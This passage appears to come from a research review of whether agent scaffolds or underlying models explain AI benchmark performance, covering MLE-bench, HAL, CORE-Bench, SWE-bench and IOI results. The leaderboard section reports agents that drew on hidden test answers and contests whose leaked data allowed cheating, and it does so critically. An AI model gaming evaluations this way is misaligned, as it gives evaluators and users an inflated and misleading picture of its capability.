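| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, answering 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly under ReAct and 84% under Planner-Actor-Rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's API, which mostly affected Opus and Sonnet under the two planning scaffolds. If the error was more common on harder questions, excluding those runs overstates the planning scaffolds' accuracy. Counting them as wrong halves the gap to 14 points, but penalises the scaffolds for an error they didn't cause. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

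The scaffolds also had different tools, with a web browser for ReAct and a search tool and text editor for the two planning scaffolds. In Starace's statistical model, the two planning scaffolds raised Opus's log-odds of a correct answer by 1.20 and 1.29 over ReAct, so the way the scaffold organised the work made little difference to Opus when the tools were the same. It did matter for Haiku, which got only 22.6% of Level 1 questions right with planner-then-executor, 23 points below its best scaffold. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, although the registered plan had included them. A separate planning step may help a model more if it can't think at length before it acts.

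Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that the scaffolds differ. Noise alone would produce a gap between the best and worst of the three scores, even if all three scaffolds were equally good.

Even so, the choice of scaffold could badly distort a comparison between models. On Level 2, Gemini's best score was 86% and Opus's was 84%, but under ReAct they scored about 69% and 56%. Comparing Gemini under its best scaffold with Opus under ReAct would put Gemini ahead by about 30 points.

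### Small average differences in three coding studies

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a model works best with its own company's scaffold, as developers often assume. It used 80 private programming tasks, with two runs of each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of them with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many companies. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% with deepagents.

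The difference is −1.25 points for Opus (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and +1.25 points for GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9), and both intervals are wide. The Opus average seems to combine two larger, opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from company code bases and 23.7 points ahead on 19 problems from programming contests. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it holds up, a different mix of tasks would have produced a clear winner.

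*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models under three open-source scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% and OpenCode and OpenHands each solved 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38% and the other two each solved 46%. The interval for Goose's eight-point deficit runs from −18 to 0 points, so the true difference could be substantial or zero.

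Token use differed far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, although it took only about 1.2 times as many turns. Some of this difference may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same advice on how to work, which removed one way scaffolds normally differ. Eight of the tasks involved machine learning. Across both models, Goose and OpenCode each succeeded in 56% of their attempts at these tasks and OpenHands in 44%, a difference of only two attempts out of 16.

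In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. They also reran unchanged pairs of model and scaffold, a control that most comparisons lack. They took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which they split into its 45 hardest bugs and 447 others.

On the hard bugs, the median share of outcomes that switched between success and failure from one run to another was 13% when the run was repeated unchanged, 13% when the scaffold changed, and 26% when the model changed. Agents also edited about the same files after a scaffold change as after a rerun.

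An equal number of changed outcomes does not prove that two scaffolds are equally good. On 45 tasks, 13% is about six outcomes. If three successes become failures and three failures become successes, the score stays the same, but if all six change in the same direction, it moves by about 13 points. Liu and Han therefore also compared average scores. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points averaged over four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). This is much stronger evidence of a small difference than the wide intervals in the other two studies.

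Some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger effects. On the larger set, OpenCode was eight to nine points behind the other scaffolds with the model Qwen3.8-27B. In 34 of OpenCode's attempts, the model's reply hit the length limit and OpenCode did not ask it to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. The model's replies hit Claude Code's limit in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard bugs, although the two were less than two points apart on the larger set.

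As in Vats and Golev's results, cost could vary more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, without a detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cheapest and most expensive scaffolds were within 10% of each other in cost. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that the HarnessTax study from Berkeley and Arena also found that success differed by only a few points across seven models and three scaffolds, while cost differed much more.

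### Variance shares for AI scientists

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, split the variation in scores among its sources instead of comparing averages. They ran three models under two scaffolds in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying chemicals, with more than 25,000 runs in total. They also used separate test questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then used these estimates to predict success.

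In the paper's statistical model, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper concludes that the underlying AI model determines performance and that work on scaffolds cannot fix the AI model's faults.

The models varied widely, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The two scaffolds, ReAct and a standard tool-calling loop, both call the model repeatedly until it finishes, and neither searches over alternative solutions. The scaffold's 1.5% share shows that these two loops were nearly interchangeable, but it is weak evidence of how much a search scaffold might add.

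Another of their experiments shows that information from outside the model can help, in this case the first steps of an earlier successful run. In the machine learning domain, which involved predicting properties of materials or molecules, one or two steps were enough for agents to improve on their usual results. In chemical identification, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Search scaffolds for machine learning also pass earlier work to later calls, so the machine learning result is consistent with the benefit of inheritance in AIRA2.

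### Why the results differ

| Study | Scaffolds compared | Models | Tasks and runs | Difference between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MARS* | Two tree-search agents | 2 | 75 contests, 3 runs | 18 to 19 points |
| Starace | A simple loop and two planning scaffolds | 5 | 139 questions, 3 attempts | 3 to 28 points |
| Arjmandi | A company's own and a general one | 2 | 80 tasks, 2 runs | About 1 point, in opposite directions |
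| Vats and Golev | Three open-source coding scaffolds | 2 | 50 tasks, 1 run | 0 to 8 points |
| Liu and Han | Three production coding scaffolds | 7 | 45 or 445 scored tasks, 1 to 3 runs | Usually under 5 points on the larger set |

A scaffold looks more valuable when it is compared with a poor one, as AIDE was with MLAB. In a programming study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A comparison that used the minimal connection would have measured mostly how well the researchers had connected the scaffold. The three coding studies compared mature scaffolds that people already use, so large differences were less likely.

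*Pairing Matters* (2026) distinguishes scaffolds that let the model choose each action from those that take it through a fixed sequence of stages. It puts OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent in the first group. Swapping one of these for another changes the prompts, tools and memory but leaves most decisions to the model. MARS, by contrast, determines which program to revise, how heavily to penalize slow programs and which lessons to show the model. In the GAIA comparison, changing the scaffold also changed the tools, which may have caused much of the gap.

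When repairing a bug, a coding agent can often check whether the repair works by running tests, under any scaffold. In a Kaggle contest there is almost always a better score to find, so it matters more how the scaffold spends the remaining hours and chooses among programs. This is probably the main reason not to apply bug-repair results directly to machine learning engineering. The choice of scaffold can matter in other programming tasks too. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of writing the rules of computer games, Claude Code had the highest success rate with every model in the scaffold comparison.

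Scaffolds matter more when a limit constrains the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model only about 20,000 tokens of context and compared two ways of handling its history. The model fixed 72 of 169 bugs, up from 43, when the scaffold shortened old tool results and intervened in stalled work. Three other models also improved with the same scaffold. Time limits can have a similar effect. In Arjmandi's study, Opus reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents, but only once with Anthropic's scaffold. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a correct solution, and a longer limit might have helped some of the others.

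Liu and Han would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks, but would detect a five-point difference about 80% of the time with 445. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks and Arjmandi's 80 were therefore too few to rule out differences that a developer would care about. Single runs can also produce spurious differences. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant lead. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

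The results are mostly consistent. Ordinary coding scaffolds seem to perform similarly on average, as long as none of them runs into a limit. A scaffold that adds search, better tools or better use of a tight budget can make a large difference.

### Whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds

A stronger model might need less help from a scaffold because it can plan and check its work without being told to, but it might also make better use of a complicated scaffold. Starace predicted that the most capable models would have the smallest gaps between scaffolds, and rejected the prediction after seeing the results.

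On the easier GAIA questions, the gaps within the Claude family shrank as the models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, they were 26, 22 and 28 points. The rejection depends heavily on Opus's results on the harder questions, where the programming-interface error did the most damage. With failed runs counted as wrong, the gaps are 20, 10 and 14 points, so Opus depends less on the scaffold than Haiku but more than Sonnet. The data therefore do not support a steady decline, but they are also weak evidence that dependence grows. GPT-5.5 had small gaps at both levels, so the company that made the model may matter as much as the model's strength.

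Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that which models benefit from a more elaborate scaffold depends on the task. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of varying strength under mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. OpenCode mainly helped weaker models when the task was to repair a known bug, but only the stronger models could reliably benefit from its extra features when writing a whole program or completing an open-ended project. They also found that the advantage of an elaborate scaffold shrank in public leaderboard results for bug repair, where OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. They switched off the models' reasoning modes in all their own runs, so their results may overstate how much current models gain from a scaffold that plans for them.

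Component tests on bug repair support the same conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied the tools, planning and memory within one simple scaffold. According to Liu and Han's summary, capable models did as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools, and at lower cost.

For machine learning engineering, the only direct evidence here is the MARS comparison. Overall, the gain from replacing AIRA-dojo with MARS was almost the same for both Gemini models, but it varied with the difficulty of the contests:

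| Contests | Gain from MARS with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain from MARS with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 22 low-complexity | 27.3 points | 18.1 points |
| 38 medium-complexity | 16.6 points | 22.8 points |
| 15 high-complexity | 11.1 points | 6.7 points |

The gain falls on the easy contests and rises on the medium ones, which resembles Hu and colleagues' pattern, but the hardest contests don't fit it. Only the change on the easy contests is more than twice its standard error. These results come from two models and three runs, so they justify testing the idea on more models but don't confirm it.

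The gap between scaffolds can also shrink because the tasks have become too easy. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in Arjmandi's study under both scaffolds, so those problems could not have revealed any difference. On Liu and Han's hard bugs, Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of 45 under all three scaffolds, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. A fair test would give stronger models harder tasks, so that each model starts with about the same success rate under the simpler scaffold. Otherwise, a scaffold may seem to have stopped mattering on a benchmark even though it would still help the same model with tasks it can't yet do reliably.

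## What public leaderboards can and cannot show

The comparison of MARS with AIRA-dojo took 900 runs of up to 24 hours each to fill four cells. A public leaderboard collects results that other people have already produced, and some of its entries share a model or a scaffold. Two such entries can serve as a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody planned, if they differ in only one respect that affects the score.

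### Contrasts within the MLE-bench leaderboard

OpenAI publishes a leaderboard of medal rates on all 75 MLE-bench contests and asks entrants to average at least three runs. Four contrasts stand out:

| What stayed the same | What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Model, 2024 | 3.3% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 17.1% (o1-preview) | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent, late 2025 | 38.7% (MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0) | 59.6% (Famou-Agent 2.0) | 20.9 |
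| PiEvolve | Running time | 52.0% (12 hours) | 61.3% (24 hours) | 9.3 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Model | 59.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 64.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4.9 |

Scores differed more between agents than between models, but the order reverses when the differences are measured as odds of a medal. Those odds were six times as high for o1-preview as for Llama, but only 2.3 times as high for Famou-Agent 2.0 as for MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0. The comparisons also come from different years and include different numbers of weak competitors, so their sizes are weak evidence about how much models and agents matter in general.

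The AIDE results give the clearest evidence of how much the model matters, because OpenAI ran all four models on the same kind of machine for the same time. PiEvolve's two entries best show the effect of running time, since they came from the same team on the same day and used the same hardware. Doubling the time helped most on the medium-complexity contests, where the medal rate rose by 13 percentage points. Some of PiEvolve's runs were incomplete, though, and the leaderboard counts missing results as failures, which may account for part of the difference.

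The difference between Famou-Agent's two entries is harder to interpret. A newer Gemini model added 4.9 points to Famou-Agent's score, but about 13 points to both MARS and AIRA-dojo in the controlled comparison. The newer model may have helped Famou-Agent less, or the agent may have changed in the two months between its entries.

The leaderboard no longer follows the state of the art. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has paused new submissions because of concerns about fairness, and developers now compile their own comparisons. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 76.0% from a single 48-hour run on each contest, 5.3 points, or four contests, above the best earlier system in its table. The other systems' scores come from their own papers or the leaderboard, with whatever models, machines and time limits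 their developers chose. *Praxist* (2026) avoids this problem by running every system it compares on the same hardware and leaving out the public scores.

### Why the contrasts do not settle attribution

Leaderboard entries differ in running time, from 12 to 36 hours, and in hardware, from one V100, a GPU from 2017, to two much faster H100s. MLEvolve and PiEvolve both scored 61.3%, but MLEvolve ran for 12 hours and PiEvolve for 24. The model named in an entry may also not be the only one used. PiEvolve used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for some of its modules, and Disarray, which has the highest score at 77.8%, combined four models from three companies.

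**Access to the test answers.** The developers of Disarray and LoongFlow disclosed that their agents used information from the test set, and the maintainers moved both to a separate list. Other agents with some access stayed on the main leaderboard. According to its developers' paper, one of these, Leeroo (50.7%), grades each program on the hidden test data and stops as soon as one wins a medal. Its score is therefore closer to pass@k over all the programs in a run than to the result of choosing one program by validation score. In the AIRA-dojo experiments, choosing the final program by its test score raised results by 9 to 13 points, which is more than the gap between most of the leading entries.

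Famou-Agent's public code included an evaluator that ranked programs by their hidden test scores, with a bonus for each medal. Its developers said the agent received feedback only from separate validation data. If the public code did produce the leaderboard results, access to the answers could explain much of the 21-point gap between agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without Famou-Agent's entries, the only remaining agents using that model are two versions of MLE-STAR-Pro, at 38.7% and 44.0%. The later version had twice the time and better hardware, so the leaderboard would have no comparison that isolates the scaffold's effect for that model. The maintainers can't easily check such cases, because by one count only 15 of the 28 entries on the main list had a complete public implementation.

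The maintainers list known problems in 11 of the 75 contests. In four, the data given to the agent reveals the answers. In one of these, the agent must predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded, and a field in the data names the person who gave the pizza. An agent that noticed all four leaks could gain up to 5.3 points without doing better machine learning. Other faults make contests harder, such as missing molecules in a chemistry data set. The maintainers postponed repairs to keep old and new entries comparable. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes four contests in a 30-contest subset that were either impossible or open to cheating, and publishes fixes for them.

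Even sound contests may not distinguish good agents from better ones. Agents never won a medal in nine of the 17 contests that Ko and colleagues used. Agents won 17 of the 31 gold medals in a single contest that had only 50 human teams, and every search policy tested did well on it.

**Knowledge of past solutions.** Many agents search the web during a run or use a library of advice drawn from earlier competitions. Jin and colleagues point out that a web search can find the winning write-up for the contest the agent is working on. Excluding that contest by name isn't always enough, because winners of a later edition may reuse code from an earlier one. The solutions may also have been in the underlying model's training data. OpenAI used a plagiarism detector to compare agents' submissions with top Kaggle solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview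 top marks*. A detector can catch copied code, but not the reuse of a winning method in newly written code.

Past solutions can help a great deal even without a leak. Jin and colleagues held out 12 Kaggle contests and had an agent write advice based on winning solutions to 148 others, none of which could have been influenced by the 12. A second agent given this advice improved on all 12 contests, and its normalised score rose by 124%. Some of what looks like better search on a leaderboard may therefore come from a better library of past solutions, and readers can't tell the two apart from the entries.

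Teams choose which results to submit, and they have little reason to submit a scaffold that failed or a model that worked badly with it. The missing model-scaffold pairs are therefore likely to be worse than the published ones, and without them a reader can't calculate how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Picking the best of many trials also inflates scores, though this is a smaller problem. If a team tested ten equally good versions of an agent, and each score had a standard error of 1.3 points, the best score would on average be about two points too high.

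A leaderboard can avoid some of these problems if its maintainers run all the evaluations themselves. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a SWE-bench leaderboard whose maintainers run every model under the same small command-line agent. This ranks the models fairly under that agent but doesn't show what another scaffold would add.

### Scaffolds and models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

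The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton University, comes closer to a crossed design. Its organisers themselves run many models on nine benchmarks, usually with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark, and record the cost. Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's results for 18 models to ask whether models or scaffolds account for more of the differences in performance.

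Benchmark and price alone explained about half of the variation in the log-odds of success (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

This result is about performance at a given price. More capable models often cost more, and because the regression accounts for price before the model, it attributes that part of their advantage to price. A model that scores much higher but also costs much more may therefore seem to contribute little. Scaffolds also affect the price. In the most extreme cases, Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. The regression result is useful to someone choosing an agent on a fixed budget, but it doesn't mean that scaffolds explain more of the difference in raw scores than models do.

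The other difficulty is that most specialist scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's effect is estimated by comparing it with whatever else ran there. This is usually HAL's general-purpose agent, which takes every action by writing Python code. If that agent is poorly suited to a benchmark, the specialist scaffold will look impressive. Gundlach and colleagues note that many scaffolds would have looked better still against a baseline without tools, and that the specialists may fit their own benchmarks too closely to do well elsewhere.

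The effect of a scaffold also varied by model. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, it helped some models and hurt others, and the models' rankings under the two scaffolds were only weakly correlated (Kendall's τ = 0.17). At that correlation, two models keep their order about 58% of the time ((1 + τ)/2), compared with 50% by chance.

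### The CORE-Bench reversal

On another HAL benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, a change of scaffold reversed the order of several models. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must reproduce particular results. The organisers published a disappointing score for Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold for these tasks. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, and they confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

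| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | about −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |

Opus 4.1 ranked first of these four models under CORE-Agent and last under Claude Code, while Opus 4.5 rose from third to first. Four of the six pairs of models changed order. Anyone who read only the standard CORE-Agent results would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4.1.

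The two Opus models, each run with two scaffolds, also show a large interaction between model and scaffold. Starting from Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent, changing only the model or only the scaffold lowers the score by about nine points, but changing both raises it by 27, which is about 45 points above the sum of the two separate effects. The Shapley shares would be 13.5 points each for the model and the scaffold, although neither change helps without the other.

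With 45 tasks, each score has a standard error of about seven points. The 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is much too large to be due to chance, but the nine-point loss for Opus 4.1 could be. The gains for the two Sonnet models are also less certain than the gain for Opus 4.5.

The organisers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Neither explanation fully fits all four results. Sonnet 4 gained 14 points although it belongs to the earlier series, and it was the weakest of the four under CORE-Agent, so by the second explanation the detailed instructions should have helped it most.

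Carlini also found grading errors unrelated to the scaffold. The benchmark's developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some other tasks were ambiguous, and one was impossible because its data was no longer online. After the organisers regraded eight tasks and removed the impossible one, the score for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%.

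Of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, 36 points came from the change of scaffold, measured with the old grading, and 17 came from better grading with the scaffold unchanged. The full 53 points are not an estimate of the scaffold's effect, because the organisers gave a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, and CORE-Agent's 42% might also have risen with the new grading. Such grading errors are easy to miss while agents are weak. When the benchmark came out, the best agent scored about 20%, and few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject.

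### How many tasks and scaffolds a ranking needs

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses HAL's data to estimate how well the leaderboard's rankings would hold up under other conditions. The data cover 29,923 attempts by 54 models under 13 scaffolds, with each reasoning setting of a model counted separately. The paper measures reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked rather than from differences that would change with new tasks or scaffolds.

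| Benchmark | Ranking of model–scaffold pairs | Ranking of models | Ranking of models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The leaderboard is very good at ranking complete agents and much worse at ranking the models inside them. Adding tasks would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of the model ranking by no more than 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Each new task is run with the same few scaffolds, so averaging over more tasks doesn't remove any advantage a model gets from suiting those scaffolds.

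Hardy and colleagues estimate that CORE-Bench Hard is the most reliable benchmark for ranking models, which seems to contradict the reversal among the Claude models. The findings probably differ because the estimate covers 34 models of very different strength, most of which will keep their places relative to one another, while the reversal involves a few strong models from one company. A ranking can reliably separate weak models from strong ones and still be a poor guide to which of the strong ones is best.

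To find out what would help, Hardy and colleagues combined all nine benchmarks in one statistical model. For b benchmarks, s scaffolds and t tasks per benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

M / [M + MB/b + MS/s + MBS/(b·s) + MT/(b·t) + E/(b·s·t)]

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. MB, MS and MT are the variances of the advantages that a model has only on certain benchmarks, scaffolds or tasks, MBS is the same for combinations of benchmark and scaffold, and E is the remaining noise. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the order unchanged. On the log-odds scale, the estimates are about 0.61 for M, 0.27 for MB, 0.13 for MS, 0.30 for MBS, 0.77 for MT and 3.29 for E. Putting them into the formula shows what different designs would achieve with 900 attempts per model:

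| Benchmarks | Tasks per benchmark | Scaffolds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 300 | 3 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 100 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | about 33 | 3 | 0.87 |

Spreading the same effort over more benchmarks and scaffolds nearly doubles the reliability and can also save money. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, while running the full set of tasks cost more than $47,000.

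These projections are rough because few scaffolds ran on more than one benchmark. Varying MS alone across its 95% interval, about 0.003 to 0.37, would put the projection for nine benchmarks and one scaffold between 0.58 and 0.90. The number of models matters less than how much they differ. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the estimates, but a leaderboard of closely matched models has a smaller M and therefore a less reliable ranking, even if its tasks are good.

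Hardy and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that scaffolds matter more than models. In their combined analysis, which doesn't adjust for price, the typical effect of a scaffold (0.79 on the log-odds scale) was almost the same as that of a model (0.78), and each was about equally likely to be the larger. The scaffold estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.74. They found an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help to solve. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without raising its total score. They add that these data can't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another, and that the scores are much less reliable than the rankings. A stable ranking on HAL is therefore weak evidence that a model has passed any fixed score.

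MLE-bench was not among the nine benchmarks, and most agents on its leaderboard appear with only one model, so there is too little overlap for a similar analysis. But if it resembles a typical HAL benchmark, its organisers could get a more reliable ranking of models with the same compute. Running each model once on all 75 contests under one scaffold would give a reliability of about 0.45. Running each model on 25 contests under each of three scaffolds would take the same 1,800 GPU-hours per model and give a reliability of about 0.55.

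## How search moves into the model

Training can move work from the scaffold into the model, although the comparisons so far treat the two as separate, interchangeable parts. AIDE needs a fixed rule to make GPT-4o draft, debug and improve a program, whereas many newer models do all three unprompted in one long run. The gain then comes from the model's weights, even though an earlier scaffold had to direct the same behaviour.

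### From sampled runs to new weights

One common way to teach this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result of each attempt. For a machine learning agent, it works roughly as follows.

1. The current model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt is a complete run, in which the model writes code, reads the output and revises.
2. A program scores the final result of each run on hidden data. This score is the reward.
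3. The training software compares the runs. In the widely used method GRPO, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the run's *advantage*.
4. An optimiser changes the weights so that the tokens the model wrote in runs with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in runs with a negative advantage less so. It ignores text that came from the computer, such as error messages.
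5. The updated model attempts new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose four runs earn rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.425 and their standard deviation 0.25, so their advantages are −1.3, −0.1, 0.3 and 1.1. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

Training on scored runs starts the same way as best-of-k search, by sampling several runs and scoring them. External search then keeps the best run and leaves the model unchanged, so the next task requires the same search again. Training uses the scores to update the model so that a single future run is more like the better ones. If runs that tested a simple version first tended to score higher, the model will do this more often without anyone programming it to. But this kind of training can only reinforce behavior that appeared in at least one sampled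 run.

Developers can also train a model to imitate successful runs, either its own or those of a stronger model. This is supervised fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an early example of a model doing work that a hand-built strategy had done before. The example comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can earn partial credit by solving a problem's subtasks and may submit up to 50 solutions per problem.

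OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 trained further on programming. The scaffold split each problem into subtasks and sampled 10,000 solutions for each subtask. It ran them on test inputs the model had written and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using test failures and a learned scoring function, and submitted solutions from the top-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

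The system scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Choosing 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The sampled programs were good enough for gold, but the selector left out many of the best ones.

OpenAI later ran its newer model o3 on the same problems without subtask prompts, grouping or a scoring function. It scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often also wrote a slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs.

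External search had not disappeared, though. OpenAI still sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computing. The model had also had more training and newer data, so the comparison changes the weights and the strategy together:

| | Simple selection | Hand-built selection |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 156 (50 at random) | 213 |
| o3 | 396 (50 with the most computing) | not reported |

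With simple selection, the newer model scored about 240 points more than the older one, while the hand-built strategy had added 57 points to the older model's score. The paper concludes that o3's learned techniques removed the need for the hand-built strategy. o3 did reach gold without it, but without a score for o3 with the strategy, we can't tell whether it would have raised o3's result further.

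Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, separate the effects of the steps a little better. Extra training on code raised the rating from 1673 for o1 to 1807 for o1-ioi. Rejecting solutions that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full search strategy raised it to 2214. Search therefore added about three times as much as the extra training, mostly through the simple public-test filter. The rating for o3 was 2724.

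### Search still helps after training

Hand-built search continued to help after o3. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Like o1-ioi's, the method samples many solutions, groups them by behaviour and ranks them.

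In a follow-up from the same group at Nvidia, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured training and search separately. They trained a small Nemotron model and scored it on the 2025 problems with one sample and with 200. The 200-sample score uses the best result on each subtask according to the true grader, so it is an upper bound, like pass@k.

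| | One sample | 200 samples | Gain from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 272 | 142 |
| After training | 291 | 461 | 170 |
| Gain from training | 161 | 189 | |

Training and sampling contributed about equally, and the interaction is positive, at 28 points. Training had not used up the benefit of search.

Most of the training gain came from imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training on 1.2 million of its worked solutions raised the one-sample score from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning then added another 11 points. When Ficek and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, the score rose only from about 130 to 149.

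They then added a search scaffold, GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, it generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and puts their scores into the next round's prompt. With it, the small model scored 468 points, above the gold threshold of 438. A much larger Nemotron model led the small one by 13 points with a single sample and by 34 after five rounds, so the larger model gained more from the search. A version built for the 2026 contest scored 535 of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.

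### One long session on MLE-bench

In machine learning engineering, some models now need little scaffolding. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* tested Malena, which runs a single coding-agent session for the full 24 hours, with no search tree, population or team of agents. Its software prompts the model to continue whenever it stops, and provides tools for registering submissions, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background.

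The researchers ran Malena and four published scaffolds on 30 MLE-bench contests with the same models, one GPU and equal time. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts, and the best of the other scaffolds won them in 47.1%. No published scaffold was significantly better than Malena with any of the stronger models. With the weaker Gemma 4 31B, the tree-search scaffold MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, though the intervals overlap.

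In the logs, the model continued the search under its own direction. With GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, Malena typically built one general program and then spent the rest of the run changing parts of it, reusing its data-loading code and trained networks. Late in the run it turned to combining several predictors. Its selection gap was 1.9 percentile points, compared with 6.8 for independent attempts. The researchers think the gap was smaller because Malena kept the same validation procedure throughout, which makes scores comparable between attempts.

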